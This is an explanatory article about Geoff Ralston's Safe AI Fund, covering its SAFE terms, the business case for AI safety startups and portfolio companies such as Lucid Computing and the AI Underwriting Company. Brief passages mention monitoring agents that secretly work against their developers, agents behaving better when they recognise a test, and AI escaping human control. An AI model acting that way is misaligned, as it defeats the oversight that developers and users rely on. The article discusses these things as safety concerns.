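# The Safe AI Fund: Geoff Ralston's venture fund for AI safety startups

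## Who runs the fund and how its investments work

The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, or Safe AI Fund (SAIF), is an American venture fund that invests in startups working on the safety and security of artificial intelligence. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, launched it in April 2025. TechCrunch reported the launch on 17 April in a story that pathipaka (2025) reposted as *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI ‘safety’ fund*. A venture fund buys stakes in private companies, many of which will fail, and relies on large gains from a few to cover the losses. SAIF invests at or before the seed round, which is a startup's first sizeable fundraising. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit with the same initials that runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is a separate organisation. FAR.AI announced the forum's independence in *Safe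 AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

SAIF defines "AI safety" broadly. In *Accelerating Safely*, the post that introduced the fund, Ralston called it "a small, focused effort" but listed a wide range of work it might back. This includes tools for alignment (making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, without harmful side effects) and for interpretability (research into what happens inside a model when it produces an output). It also includes better information security, help for consumers in spotting disinformation, forecasting tools, early warning of new pathogens, and software for negotiating treaties. Ralston was open to different areas of the field but "very selective on people and ideas". The investor directory Superscout's entry *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)* lists fully autonomous weapons as an exclusion.

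### Ralston and the partners

Ralston studied computer science at Dartmouth and Stanford and later earned an MBA at INSEAD. INSEAD's *Geoff Ralston* gives the fullest account of his career. He and his team built RocketMail, one of the first email services to run in a browser, which Yahoo bought in 1997 and turned into Yahoo Mail. At Yahoo, Ralston ran engineering, then a division, and finally became chief product officer. He held that post until 2006, according to *Geoff Ralston*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He then became chief executive of Lala, an online music company that Apple bought in 2009 according to MATS, or 2010 according to INSEAD.

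Ralston's background in startup accelerators helps explain SAIF. In 2011 he became a partner at Y Combinator (YC) and co-founded Imagine K12, an accelerator for education companies that merged into YC in 2016. An accelerator takes in new startups in batches, makes a small investment in each on standard terms, and advises the founders intensively for a few months. YC's programme ends with a "demo day", when founders present to investors. YC has funded more than 5,000 companies since 2005, including Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe.

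In May 2019 Sam Altman stepped down as president of YC to focus on OpenAI, one of the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Altman (2019) announced Ralston as his successor and recalled him lying on the floor of Stripe's first office, helping the founders mark up a contract for hours. Ralston held the job until the end of 2022. He announced his departure in *Welcome Home, Garry Tan* (Ralston, 2022), writing that he was "not actually the retiring type". He then toured the world giving talks that were supposed to be about startups, but "I would always just talk about AI," he told TIME (*Geoff Ralston*, 2026).

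Ralston explained why this interest became a fund, and not a think tank or a campaign: "I worked at YC for 12 years. I kind of have a hammer." He had also been an angel investor, putting his own money into more than 100 startups. He wrote Angelcalc, a free tool that uses the same arithmetic that governs SAIF's returns to work out who owns what once early investments turn into shares.

Private Equity International's *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, an entry in a trade database, is the only source that identifies Ralston's partners. It lists Geoff Ralston as founder and Michael Ralston and Nick Ralston as partners, all in Mountain View, California, but includes no biographies or information about whether the three are related. The names may be correct, but the entry deserves some caution because the news stories attached to it are about a different investor called SAIF, which put money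 into a Chinese dating app. Ralston's launch post names only himself as the founders' adviser and does not identify who else "we" refers to.

### The standard offer

SAIF makes the same basic offer to every startup it selects. McKay reported the launch terms in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*: $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap, weekly office hours with Ralston, coaching for applications to YC, and introductions to his network of investors. The fund's initials are a pun on SAFE, short for simple agreement for future equity, a contract that gives the investor shares at a later date.

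Office hours, a YC practice, are regular meetings where founders review their business with someone who has seen many others. Ralston committed to helping them set priorities, raise seed money and find "product market fit", which means having something customers want. SAIF had made nearly 30 investments by August 2026, so an hour a week with each company would take up most of his working week. The meetings presumably become less frequent as companies mature, though the published descriptions of the offer give no end date.

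SAIF's coaching for YC applications shows that it expects to invest in startups before YC does. McKay called the fund a "pre-accelerator stepping stone", and its prices fit that description. YC's standard deal includes $125,000 for 7% of a company, which values the company at about $1.8 million, plus $375,000 on terms that depend on what later investors get. SAIF invests earlier, at a valuation of up to $10 million. Founders therefore give up very little of their company to SAIF, which pays a fairly high price for startups at their riskiest stage.

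SAIF has no fixed application deadline, according to the funding directory Granted. It mainly backs companies in the United States but will consider others, according to *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, an entry on an effective altruism opportunities board. It funds only for-profit companies, since Ralston's premise is that AI safety can be profitable.

### What $100,000 buys

Valuing a company with two founders and no revenue is mostly guesswork. Carolynn Levy of Y Combinator created the SAFE in 2013 so that investors and founders could postpone the valuation. According to Y Combinator's *The SAFE*, the investor pays now, and the contract automatically converts into shares when the company raises a priced round, in which it sells shares at an agreed price. Unlike a loan, a SAFE carries no interest and has no repayment date. Under the standard form, Y Combinator's *SAFE (Simple Agreement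 for Future Equity)* (2023), the holder has no vote until the SAFE converts.

The valuation cap is usually the only term the two sides negotiate. It sets the highest company valuation at which the SAFE will convert, so a lower cap gives the investor a larger stake. How large depends on whether the cap is "post-money" or "pre-money", that is, whether the capped valuation includes the money raised on SAFEs. With a post-money cap the calculation is one division:

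$$\text{stake} = \frac{\text{amount invested}}{\text{post-money cap}} = \frac{\$100{,}000}{\$10{,}000{,}000} = 1\%$$

With a pre-money cap, SAIF's share is slightly smaller and much less predictable. If the same company raised another $1 million on SAFEs with the same cap, SAIF's share would be $100,000 out of $11.1 million, or 0.9%, and a new pool of shares for employees could reduce it further.

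SAIF's cap is probably post-money. Superscout and Granted both describe it that way, but they are directories that compile other people's information, and McKay's report mentions only a "$10 million cap". The stronger evidence is that YC replaced its pre-money SAFE with a post-money version in 2018, according to Y Combinator's *Download the Safe*, and Ralston, as a former YC president, would have had little reason to use the old one. The figures below assume a post-money cap.

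Suppose a startup has 10 million shares, including those set aside for employees, and no other SAFEs. For SAIF to own 1% after conversion, the total must be 10,000,000 ÷ 0.99, or about 10,101,000 shares, of which SAIF receives about 101,000. If the startup then joins YC and sells YC 7% on another post-money SAFE, SAIF keeps its 1%, because post-money SAFEs dilute the founders and employees but not one another.

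The priced round does dilute SAIF, meaning that its percentage of the company falls because the company issues new shares while SAIF holds the same number as before. If the new investors buy 20% of the company, everyone else's percentage shrinks to 80% of what it was, and SAIF's 1% becomes 0.8%. Investors in such rounds often also insist that the company set aside extra shares for future employees. If those shares make up another 10% of the company after the round, SAIF ends with 0.7%.

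This all assumes that the round values the company well above the cap. When it doesn't, the cap has no effect. According to Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide*, the SAFE converts at either the capped price or the price the new investors pay, whichever gives the holder more shares. Suppose the startup raises money at a pre-money valuation of $5 million, which is the value of the company just before the new cash arrives. SAIF's $100,000 then converts at the new investors' lower price and buys 2%, which falls to 1.6% after the sale of 20% to the new investors.

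| Pre-money valuation of the next round | SAIF's stake before the new money | Stake after the round sells 20% | Value of the stake at the round's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2% | 1.6% | $100,000 |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.8% | $100,000 |
| $20 million | 1% | 0.8% | $200,000 |
| $40 million | 1% | 0.8% | $400,000 |

*Worked illustration, assuming a post-money cap and no new shares for employees.*

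In a weak round, then, SAIF gets a larger share of a company with a lower valuation, and its stake is worth on paper what it invested. The founders end up owning less. SAIF shows a gain only if a round values the company above the $10 million cap. In practice the valuation must be a little higher than that, because new investors usually count the extra employee shares in the pre-money valuation, which lowers the price per share. In an example from the YC guide, a SAFE with an $8 million cap that should have bought 10% converts into 10.3%, even though the round's pre-money valuation is $8.8 million.

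If another company buys a startup before it raises a priced round, a SAFE holder receives either its money back or its percentage of the sale price, whichever is more. On SAIF's terms, a $30 million sale would bring the fund 1%, or $300,000. A $5 million sale would return the original $100,000, since 1% would be only $50,000. If the startup closes down instead, SAIF is entitled to its $100,000 after creditors are paid, but a failed startup rarely has much left by then.

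An investor with a pro rata right can limit dilution by buying more shares in each new round. YC publishes an optional side letter that grants this right. To stay at 1% through a round that raised $5 million for 20% of a company, SAIF would have to invest another $50,000, half the amount of its first cheque. The published descriptions of SAIF's offer don't mention a pro rata right, and no public source shows whether the fund makes follow-on investments.

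### How much money, and whose

The fund's size is not public. At launch, Ralston declined to tell McKay how large it was, who had backed it, or how many startups it would invest in. The standard terms allow a rough estimate of $3 million, based on 30 cheques of $100,000. This figure is illustrative rather than reported. SAIF has made slightly fewer than 30 investments, some cheques may have been larger or smaller, and any follow-on money would be extra.

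Three million dollars is tiny for a venture fund, and SAIF's small stakes make it hard to earn back. If a company later raises three priced rounds and sells 20% in each, SAIF's 1% stake shrinks to about 0.5% (1% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That company would have to sell for $600 million to return the whole $3 million, which would probably take many years and leave no profit. Several smaller sales could also add up to $3 million, since a 0.5% stake earns back a standard cheque when the company sells for $20 million.

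Venture firms commonly cover salaries and rent from an annual fee of about 2% of the fund. At the estimated $3 million, that fee would be $60,000, less than one professional salary in Mountain View. Unless the fund is much larger than its standard cheques suggest, it could hardly support its staff this way. That fits the one public statement about the source of the money, an August 2026 TIME profile, which said that Ralston "used his money" to launch SAIF and quoted him as being more willing to "sacrifice dollars" for a better future than to become a public figure. The profile does not give an amount or say whether other people have invested since. The "institutional investors" mentioned in directory entries are people SAIF introduces its startups to, not backers of the fund.

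## Why Ralston thinks AI safety can be a business

Ralston started a venture fund rather than giving his money to AI safety research partly out of habit, as his remark about the hammer suggests, and partly because he believes companies can make money by making AI safer. He made this argument in the April 2025 launch post and more fully in an opinion essay for the AI news site Transformer. He also fears much worse harms from AI than the business case depends on.

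### Ralston's view of AI

Ralston thinks of AI as more than a tool. According to the summary of *Stop What Could Go Wrong and Build a Safer AI Future* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Sure Shot Entrepreneur, he described AI systems as entities that will change how people work, live and relate to each other. The episode also covered the difference between tools and agents. Unlike a tool such as a spreadsheet, an agent takes a goal and picks its own steps, some of which its user may not foresee.

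In an interview for Coeus Collective's *The AGI Mirror*, Ralston questioned the common view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only predict plausible text and do not really think. He suggested machine thought may be closer to human thought than people assume. In August 2026 he told TIME that today's systems have minds we only partly understand and that future ones may escape our control. He also called the frontier labs, for the most part, "incredibly irresponsible", though he thought some meant well. TIME did not report which labs or what conduct he had in mind.

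The claim about minds is the most disputable of these, but the fund doesn't depend on it. An agent that deletes a company's database does the same damage whether or not it has a mind, and the company will want to prevent that.

### The investment argument

Ralston assumes that AI development will speed up. He wrote in the launch post that whether to accelerate "is no longer the question", and that the open question was whether people could do it safely. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he called acceleration "understandable" given competition from China and between American companies. Anyone who wants to slow AI down will reject this assumption and some of the argument that rests on it.

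He then argues that a technology becomes widely used only once people trust it, and that safety creates trust. If nobody reduces AI's risks, "the acceleration everyone wants will stall". Businesses that want to use AI should therefore be willing to pay for whatever makes it trustworthy. Investors who back safety startups "are chasing returns", and wider adoption follows as a side effect. Ralston aimed this financial case at a Silicon Valley audience that, he complained, had come to treat "safety" as a dirty word and dismiss people who raised it as "decels".

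The weakest part of Ralston's argument is the step from the need for safety companies to their ability to make money. He asked whether they can become profitable, lasting businesses and answered "They must", because philanthropy and regulation alone will not be enough. That explains why such companies would be useful, but it isn't evidence that they will find customers.

He has a stronger case about the supply of capital. In *AI safety needs startups*, Lysander Mawby, a safety startup founder, and Josh Landes of BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, estimated that venture investors put about $190 billion into AI in 2025. They noted that one company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. Philanthropic funding can also disappear suddenly. The FTX Future Fund had granted roughly $32 million to AI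 safety projects in six months when it collapsed in 2022, according to *Why AI safety should be for profit*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

This gap may be narrowing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a bet that "a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive", with too few organisations ready to use it. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that major donors hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations would hurt both the donors and the venture investors who are supposed to be the alternative.

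### Who pays in aviation and cybersecurity

Ralston uses two analogies to argue that safety and growth are linked. The first is air travel. An estimated five billion passengers a year board planes "without a second thought" because of decades of work on safety.

Aviation history partly supports him. In the 1920s American aviation companies lobbied for federal safety rules because they believed flying could not become a large business without them, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. But the demand for safety came mostly from regulation rather than from customers choosing to buy it. Regulators certify aircraft designs, license pilots and can ground a whole fleet. Airlines pay to comply and recover the cost through fares. Suppliers of safety equipment have benefited from such rules. In the 1970s, for example, the US regulator required large airliners to carry a system that warns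 pilots when they are flying towards the ground.

Airlines have not always bought optional safety features. On Boeing's 737 MAX, an alert for conflicting sensor readings worked only if the airline had paid for an extra cockpit display. Neither of the airlines whose planes crashed in 2018 and 2019 had bought the display. Boeing later made the alert standard.

Ralston considers cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry, a closer parallel. Independent cybersecurity companies sell protection directly to businesses, as SAIF's startups hope to. *Why AI safety should be for profit* traces the market to the rising cost of breaches, which created customers for firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Some of that cost is direct damage from an attack, and laws and contracts add a good deal more. Since 2003 California has required companies to tell people when hackers obtain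 their personal data, European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and card networks impose security standards on shops.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, estimates that IT security makes up about 5–10% of the IT market. If AI safety took the same share of the AI market, every $100 billion spent on AI would bring $5–10 billion for safety. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn allowed that the share could be much lower if alignment proves easy, or much higher if safety becomes the main obstacle to using AI. He has an interest in the size of this market, since Apollo was becoming a for-profit company when he wrote.

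The cybersecurity market also leaves out those who cannot pay. *Introducing Securing America's Infrastructure Foundation* (Neuberger, 2026) describes school districts, small cities and rural hospitals that are regularly attacked but lack the money or staff to defend themselves. Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, wrote it to introduce a non-profit to help them.

Recent AI scandals fit the cybersecurity pattern better than they fit Ralston's claim about trust. *Why AI safety should be for profit* cites the case of xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced 4.4 million images in nine days, 1.8 million of them sexualised depictions of women. xAI restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation. Character.AI, a chatbot company, announced new safety features after families sued over teenagers' suicides. People had adopted both products before these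 changes, so adoption didn't depend much on trust in their safety. Legal pressure seems to have done more to prompt the changes, but a company under that pressure can fix its own product without buying anything from a startup.

### What qualifies for investment

The launch post's list of wanted companies covers several quite different markets. In his launch report, McKay added governance and compliance tools, and security for AI companies' intellectual property. The table shows who might pay for each kind of product.

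| Product | Likely customers | Reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Most businesses, including AI developers | Theft and downtime cost them directly |
| Governance and compliance tools | Companies subject to AI rules | Avoiding fines and winning cautious clients |
| Alignment and interpretability tools | AI developers | More reliable models, though large labs can build their own tools |
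| "Superhuman" forecasting | Investors, insurers, governments | Better decisions |
| Negotiation tools for trade and treaties | Companies and governments | Better or faster agreements |
| Help in spotting disinformation | Consumers, perhaps through publishers or platforms | Weak, since consumers are used to free services |
| Early warning of biothreats and new pathogens | Mainly governments | Protecting the public |

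*The customers and their reasons are inferences from the products.*

The products at the top of the table have the most obvious buyers. A pathogen warning system could be worth far more to the world, but everyone benefits from an early warning whether or not they paid for it, so it probably needs a government customer. Forecasting and negotiation tools could sell well for reasons unrelated to AI. Ralston counts them as safety products, presumably because better predictions and agreements would help governments manage AI and other dangers.

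According to the startup newsletter Slidebean, Ralston ruled out investing in autonomous weapons and technology that enables bioweapons, but would consider products designed to stop either. Superscout describes the weapons exclusion more narrowly, as covering "fully autonomous" weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that there is no agreed definition, and that weapons range from wholly human-controlled to capable of killing with no human input. A drone that finds its own target but waits for a person's approval would fall outside a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but perhaps inside a ban on autonomous ones.

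### Objections to for-profit safety

Buyers may pay for protection against everyday failures but neglect rare disasters, because a company bears only part of the loss from a disaster. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs an AI agent with a 20% chance each year of a mistake that costs the company $500,000. A product that halves the chance saves the company an expected $50,000 a year, so a price of $30,000 looks reasonable. Now suppose the agent also has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs society $1 trillion. Halving that chance would save society an expected $5 million a year. But the company can lose no more than the $50 million it is worth, so it would save an expected $250 a year and has no reason to pay more than that.

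The threat of lawsuits cannot close this gap, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the damages. A legal requirement to use the product might close it. So the market Ralston wants depends most on regulation where the potential harm is greatest.

Hobbhahn replied that a product can sell because it solves common problems and still help with rare ones. Companies might buy a monitoring system to stop agents leaking private data, and the system's makers could then adapt it to catch an agent secretly working against its developers. Access controls that keep out human intruders can also restrain a misaligned AI. This works only if lessons from today's systems carry over to much more powerful ones, an assumption Hobbhahn called "load-bearing". He accepted that his argument should not persuade people who think safety mainly needs theoretical breakthroughs. He expected monitoring to be the best example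 but said nobody had yet verified this in practice.

Even if the right product exists, commercial pressure can pull a company away from it. Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, argued in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* that for-profits "massively distort" their founders' incentives, because customers mostly want their own lives to get better straight away. Non-profits "slightly distort" them, Woods wrote, since donors usually want to improve the world too. Woods therefore recommends trying a non-profit first.

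Hobbhahn described how the drift might happen. A startup that sells safety tests to AI labs might find that the labs also want capability tests and training environments, and pay more for them. Or it might find too few labs to support it and turn to ordinary business customers, whose problems have little to do with extreme risks. At each step the founders can tell themselves that more revenue now means more safety work later. Critics often cite OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2024 it had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, according to *Why AI safety should be for profit*.

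Mawby and Landes answered that research groups also have bad incentives, such as pleasing grantmakers and chasing prestigious publications, and can spend years on the wrong problem without noticing. Sales, they argued, at least show whether anybody wants the work. They described mission drift as "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was poor. They have a fair point about usefulness to customers, but sales show very little about whether a product makes a catastrophe less likely.

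SAIF has little power to stop a company drifting away from safety. It would typically own about 1% and have no vote until its SAFE converts. Later investors will put in far more, and a defender of safety startups conceded in a discussion of *There should be more alignment-driven startups* that founders may optimise for what appeals to investors. Ralston's main influence is his advice. A central part of it is to find product-market fit, which often means changing the product until it sells. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post recommended building whatever sells, then returning to safety with more money and a larger team, but SAIF's published terms don't oblige a founder to return.

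Some safety tools may also speed up AI development. A founder of Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, raised this worry about such tools in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* In the discussion of *AI safety needs startups*, a critic went further and argued that AI's failures usefully slow development, so a lab with a better alignment technique would move faster at the same level of risk. Another participant replied that money and national security drive the AI race, and that better alignment research would hardly change its speed.

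This objection applies to Ralston's argument more than most, because he presents faster adoption as a benefit of safety. If AI will accelerate regardless, a tool that removes some danger and adds a little speed is probably worth having. But if slowing down is still possible and would leave more time to solve the hard problems, the extra speed is a drawback to weigh against the tool's benefits. In the launch post, Ralston assumes that AI will accelerate regardless, without arguing for it.

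Ralston wrote that existential threats from misaligned systems, authoritarian rule made permanent by surveillance, and the breakdown of a shared sense of reality are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions" and need public investment, international cooperation, and long-term research into alignment and governance. The loss of control he described to TIME is one of these threats, so by his own account SAIF's investments can only partly address one of his greatest fears. When he later turned to catastrophic biological risk, he sought $2.5 billion from philanthropists.

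## What the portfolio companies do

SAIF had invested in nearly 30 companies by August 2026, according to TIME, but public sources confirm the names of only three: Lucid Computing, the AI Underwriting Company and Chimera Cybersecurity. Ralston named them in his essay for Transformer, presumably because they suited an argument about profit. He wrote that the fund had also backed companies working on biothreats, identity assurance, fact verification and data centre security, but did not name them.

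Investor directories name more companies, but they are poor evidence. Superscout lists eight holdings, including Chimera. The data platform Fundable lists only one investment, in a company not among Superscout's eight. Superscout also says SAIF typically leads investment rounds, while Fundable lists none that it led. This section therefore doesn't name the unconfirmed companies, though their lines of work give some idea of what else the fund may own.

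### Lucid Computing

Lucid Computing sells evidence of where an AI model ran and on what hardware. According to MATS's *Lucid Computing*, the company's founders are Kristian Rönn, who worked on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Greg Kollmer, an engineer.

A business that rents computing power usually has to take the provider's word for where the work happens. A contract can promise that data will stay in the European Union, but the invoice doesn't show which machine did the processing. US export controls have the same weakness, because licences to ship advanced AI chips depend on promises about where the chips will end up, and officials have little beyond paperwork and spot checks to enforce them. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk that FAR.AI published, the speaker described a data centre in Singapore that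 Nvidia inspected and approved, but that was empty when the inspectors came back a week or two later.

Lucid's answer to the location problem relies on timing. A trusted device at a known place, which Lucid calls a landmark node, sends the chip a message. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

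$$\text{distance} \le \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

Here *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away. A dishonest operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Each landmark gives a circle that must contain the chip, so using several landmarks narrows the possible area to where the circles overlap.

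The area is still fairly large because signals move more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum, and network equipment adds varying delays. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

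The method also fails if someone gets hold of the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that an attacker with physical access to a chip might extract the key. A computer next to the landmark could then answer for a chip thousands of miles away. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

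Lucid uses trusted execution environments to check what the chip is doing, which timing can't show. These are sealed areas of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When software loads, the system computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. The hardware uses a key certified by the manufacturer to sign a report containing these hashes. Anyone who knows the correct hash for a model can then check whether that model was the one running.

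Lucid packages the result as an "AI Passport", a receipt that records the model's identity, the outcome of any policy checks and the state of the machine. Customers can download the underlying evidence and check it against the public certificates of AMD, Intel and Nvidia, according to Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification*. This means they have to trust the chip makers but not Lucid.

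An AI developer could use such a receipt to show that the model answering customers is the same one it tested for dangerous capabilities, but not that the tests were any good. Lucid also cannot detect a secret data centre, because its registry contains only enrolled chips. This limitation matters most for the highest-stakes use, an agreement between rival governments to limit the training of powerful models. Verification would help an honest government prove that its declared data centres were within the limit, but finding undeclared ones would still take intelligence work.

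Lucid has signed its first commercial contracts and currently earns its money from engineering services and from renting out its own computing clusters, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). The company hopes to turn one-off projects into something it can sell repeatedly. The strongest guarantees require one operator to control the whole system. Owning the clusters therefore makes the evidence easier to produce, but the same requirement makes the product harder to add to another company's cloud.

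The same article is the only source for Lucid's latest funding, a $13 million seed round on 4 November 2026, and lists SAIF among the investors. It also gives enough detail to estimate a valuation. A French property media group paid $249,992 for 0.24% of the company, which implies that the whole was worth about $104 million:

$$\frac{\$249{,}992}{0.0024} \approx \$104\text{ million}$$

The estimate assumes that Lucid sold the full $13 million of shares. If SAIF had earlier bought 1% on its standard terms, the round would have diluted that to just under 0.9%, worth about $900,000 on paper. SAIF's actual terms are not public. It may be on the list because it put in new money, or only because an earlier SAFE turned into shares. A $100,000 cheque is less than 1% of what Lucid raised and can't by itself explain the company's progress.

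Lucid also has a new competitor in Nvidia. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in December that Nvidia is requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run its own location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia had not given a start date, according to Voltgrid News. If the tool satisfies export regulators, cloud operators will have little reason to pay Lucid for the same check. Lucid could still sell evidence about which model ran, and it could offer an independent check, since Nvidia profits from selling the chips it would be monitoring.

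### The AI Underwriting Company

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) aims to let businesses insure themselves against mistakes by AI agents. Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, founded it with Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of the AI evaluator METR. A policy might cover, for example, a sales agent that exposes customers' personal information or a finance assistant that misquotes tax rules, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025).

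AIUC combines a standard, an audit and an insurance policy. The standard, AIUC-1, sets out the safeguards an AI agent should have. It draws on documents including the EU AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and adds requirements specific to agents. Auditors try to make the agent fail, for instance by getting it to leak data or invent facts. The result affects the price of the policy, much as airbags may make a car cost less to insure.

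Suppose an agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. An insurer should expect to pay $40,000 a year in claims, and will charge more than that to cover its costs. If the safeguards in the standard halve the risk, expected claims fall to $20,000 and the insurer can cut the premium by a similar amount. The company selling the agent then has a reason to pay for safeguards even if its customers never ask about them.

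This works only if the audits predict losses, and nobody has many years of claims data on AI agents to test whether they do. Insurers can rely on averages for house fires because the fires are mostly independent, but thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from certification and so has a reason to grant certificates too easily. Having to pay claims would discourage that, but AIUC describes its policies as backed by established insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. If those insurers bear most of the losses, they will have to be the ones who insist on strict certification.

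The policies cover losses of up to $50 million, a large sum for a leaked database but a tiny fraction of the damage from a pandemic. Because its losses are capped, the insurer will neglect rare disasters when it sets prices, for the same reason that buyers of safety products neglect them. The standard could still require safeguards against these disasters, even if the policy doesn't cover them.

Kvist predicted that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. By comparison, cyber insurance, which has existed since the 1990s, brought in roughly $15 billion in premiums worldwide in 2024. At its public launch in July 2025, AIUC told Fortune that it was working with several business customers and insurers but did not name them.

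The company raised $15 million in a seed round led by the investor Nat Friedman. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* puts its value after that round at $57.4 million and gives its legal name as Caliber Labs, PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. This may offer a little protection against the drift away from safety that critics of for-profit companies fear. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an entry in a trade database, listed the business as active in mid-2026, with no further funding rounds.

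The published accounts of the round do not name SAIF as an investor, so Ralston's essay is the only confirmation of its stake. The size of that stake depends on when SAIF invested. A standard cheque before the round would have left it with about 0.7% of the company, while $100,000 invested in the round itself would have bought only 0.17%. SAIF probably had little to do with the round's success. Kvist told Fortune that Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years and decided to invest after a 90-minute meeting.

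### Chimera Cybersecurity

Chimera Cybersecurity is the least documented of the three. Ralston describes it in one sentence as a company that uses an AI-based defence system to protect small businesses from digital attacks in real time. Superscout's listing adds almost nothing. Chimera's funding, customer numbers, test results and status in late 2026 are not public.

Suppose a small company's computers log 100,000 events a day, and its security software wrongly flags 0.1% of them as suspicious. Somebody then has to look through 100 false alarms a day to find a real attack. Unlike a bank, a dental practice can't pay a team to do this around the clock. An AI system that investigated the alarms itself and blocked attacks without waiting for a person would give small businesses protection they couldn't otherwise afford. But it would also do damage whenever it blocked a legitimate payment or locked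 out an employee, so its error rate matters a great deal.

Chimera fits Ralston's business case better than it addresses his fears about AI. Small businesses already lose money to hackers, so they have a reason to buy protection even if no regulator requires it. But protecting them would do little to stop an advanced AI system from escaping human control, except perhaps by making a few more computers harder to take over.

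### The unnamed companies

Four of the seven unconfirmed companies on Superscout's list work on AI agents. Their products include a simulator for testing agents and a "zero-trust" platform, which would typically check each action an agent attempts, even after the agent has logged in. For example, an agent that reads invoices would not be allowed to pay them.

Simulated tests are good at finding common failures but much worse at finding rare ones. If an agent completes *n* independent test runs without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Three thousand clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above about one in 1,000, but ruling out rates above one in 100,000 would take 300,000. Even those runs would mean little if the agent could recognise a test and behave better during it. Strict limits on what an agent can do help with both problems because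 they don't depend on predicting how it will fail.

Another company on the list does interpretability research, which could matter a good deal for catastrophic risk because it might reveal a model's hidden goal before the goal shows in its behaviour. The other two work on the reliability of news and on protection from deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Those two at least match fact verification and identity assurance, areas where Ralston has said the fund invests. Identity assurance has obvious buyers, such as a bank that needs to confirm that the customer on a video call is real.

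Ralston has also confirmed investments in companies working on biothreats and data centre security, but he hasn't described their products. Work on biothreats could mean detecting new pathogens, or screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. Data centre security could mean protecting ordinary business data, or preventing the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. A thief could run the model without its developer's supervision and train away its safeguards.

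### Holdings against the wish list

The table compares these investments with the kinds of company Ralston asked for in the launch post and with the governance tools McKay reported.

| What the fund asked for | Investments Ralston has confirmed | Unconfirmed directory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Chimera; data centre security (unnamed) | A security platform for agents |
| Governance and compliance | Lucid; AIUC | Tools for testing and governing agents |
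| Help in spotting disinformation | Fact verification and identity assurance (unnamed) | News reliability; deepfake protection |
| Early warning of biothreats | Work on biothreats (unnamed) | None |
| Alignment and interpretability | None | An interpretability company |
| Forecasting | None | None |
| Negotiation tools | None | None |

*The matches are approximate, and some companies could fit more than one row.*

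Most of the confirmed investments address ordinary commercial problems: fraud, hacking, false information and liability for an agent's mistakes. The biothreat work is the most directly connected to catastrophic risk. Lucid's work could also help reduce that risk if governments ever agree to limit AI development and want to check compliance. Data centre security is relevant to catastrophic risk only if it protects the most capable models from well-resourced thieves.

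None of the named portfolio companies works on alignment, which is the most striking gap given how much Ralston worries about losing control of AI. More than 20 holdings remain unnamed, though, and one interpretability company among them would fill that gap. It would not be surprising if the fund had no alignment investments, since the large labs that might buy alignment tools can build their own.

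Even the directories list no forecasting or negotiation tools. Lucid might partly make up for the lack of negotiation tools, because governments are more likely to sign an agreement if they can check that the others are keeping it.

There are no public reports of a sale or closure among the three named companies, and Lucid's seed round is their only large fundraising in 2026. The unnamed companies may have done better or worse. Startups tend to announce funding rounds but close quietly, so any failures would take longer to become public.

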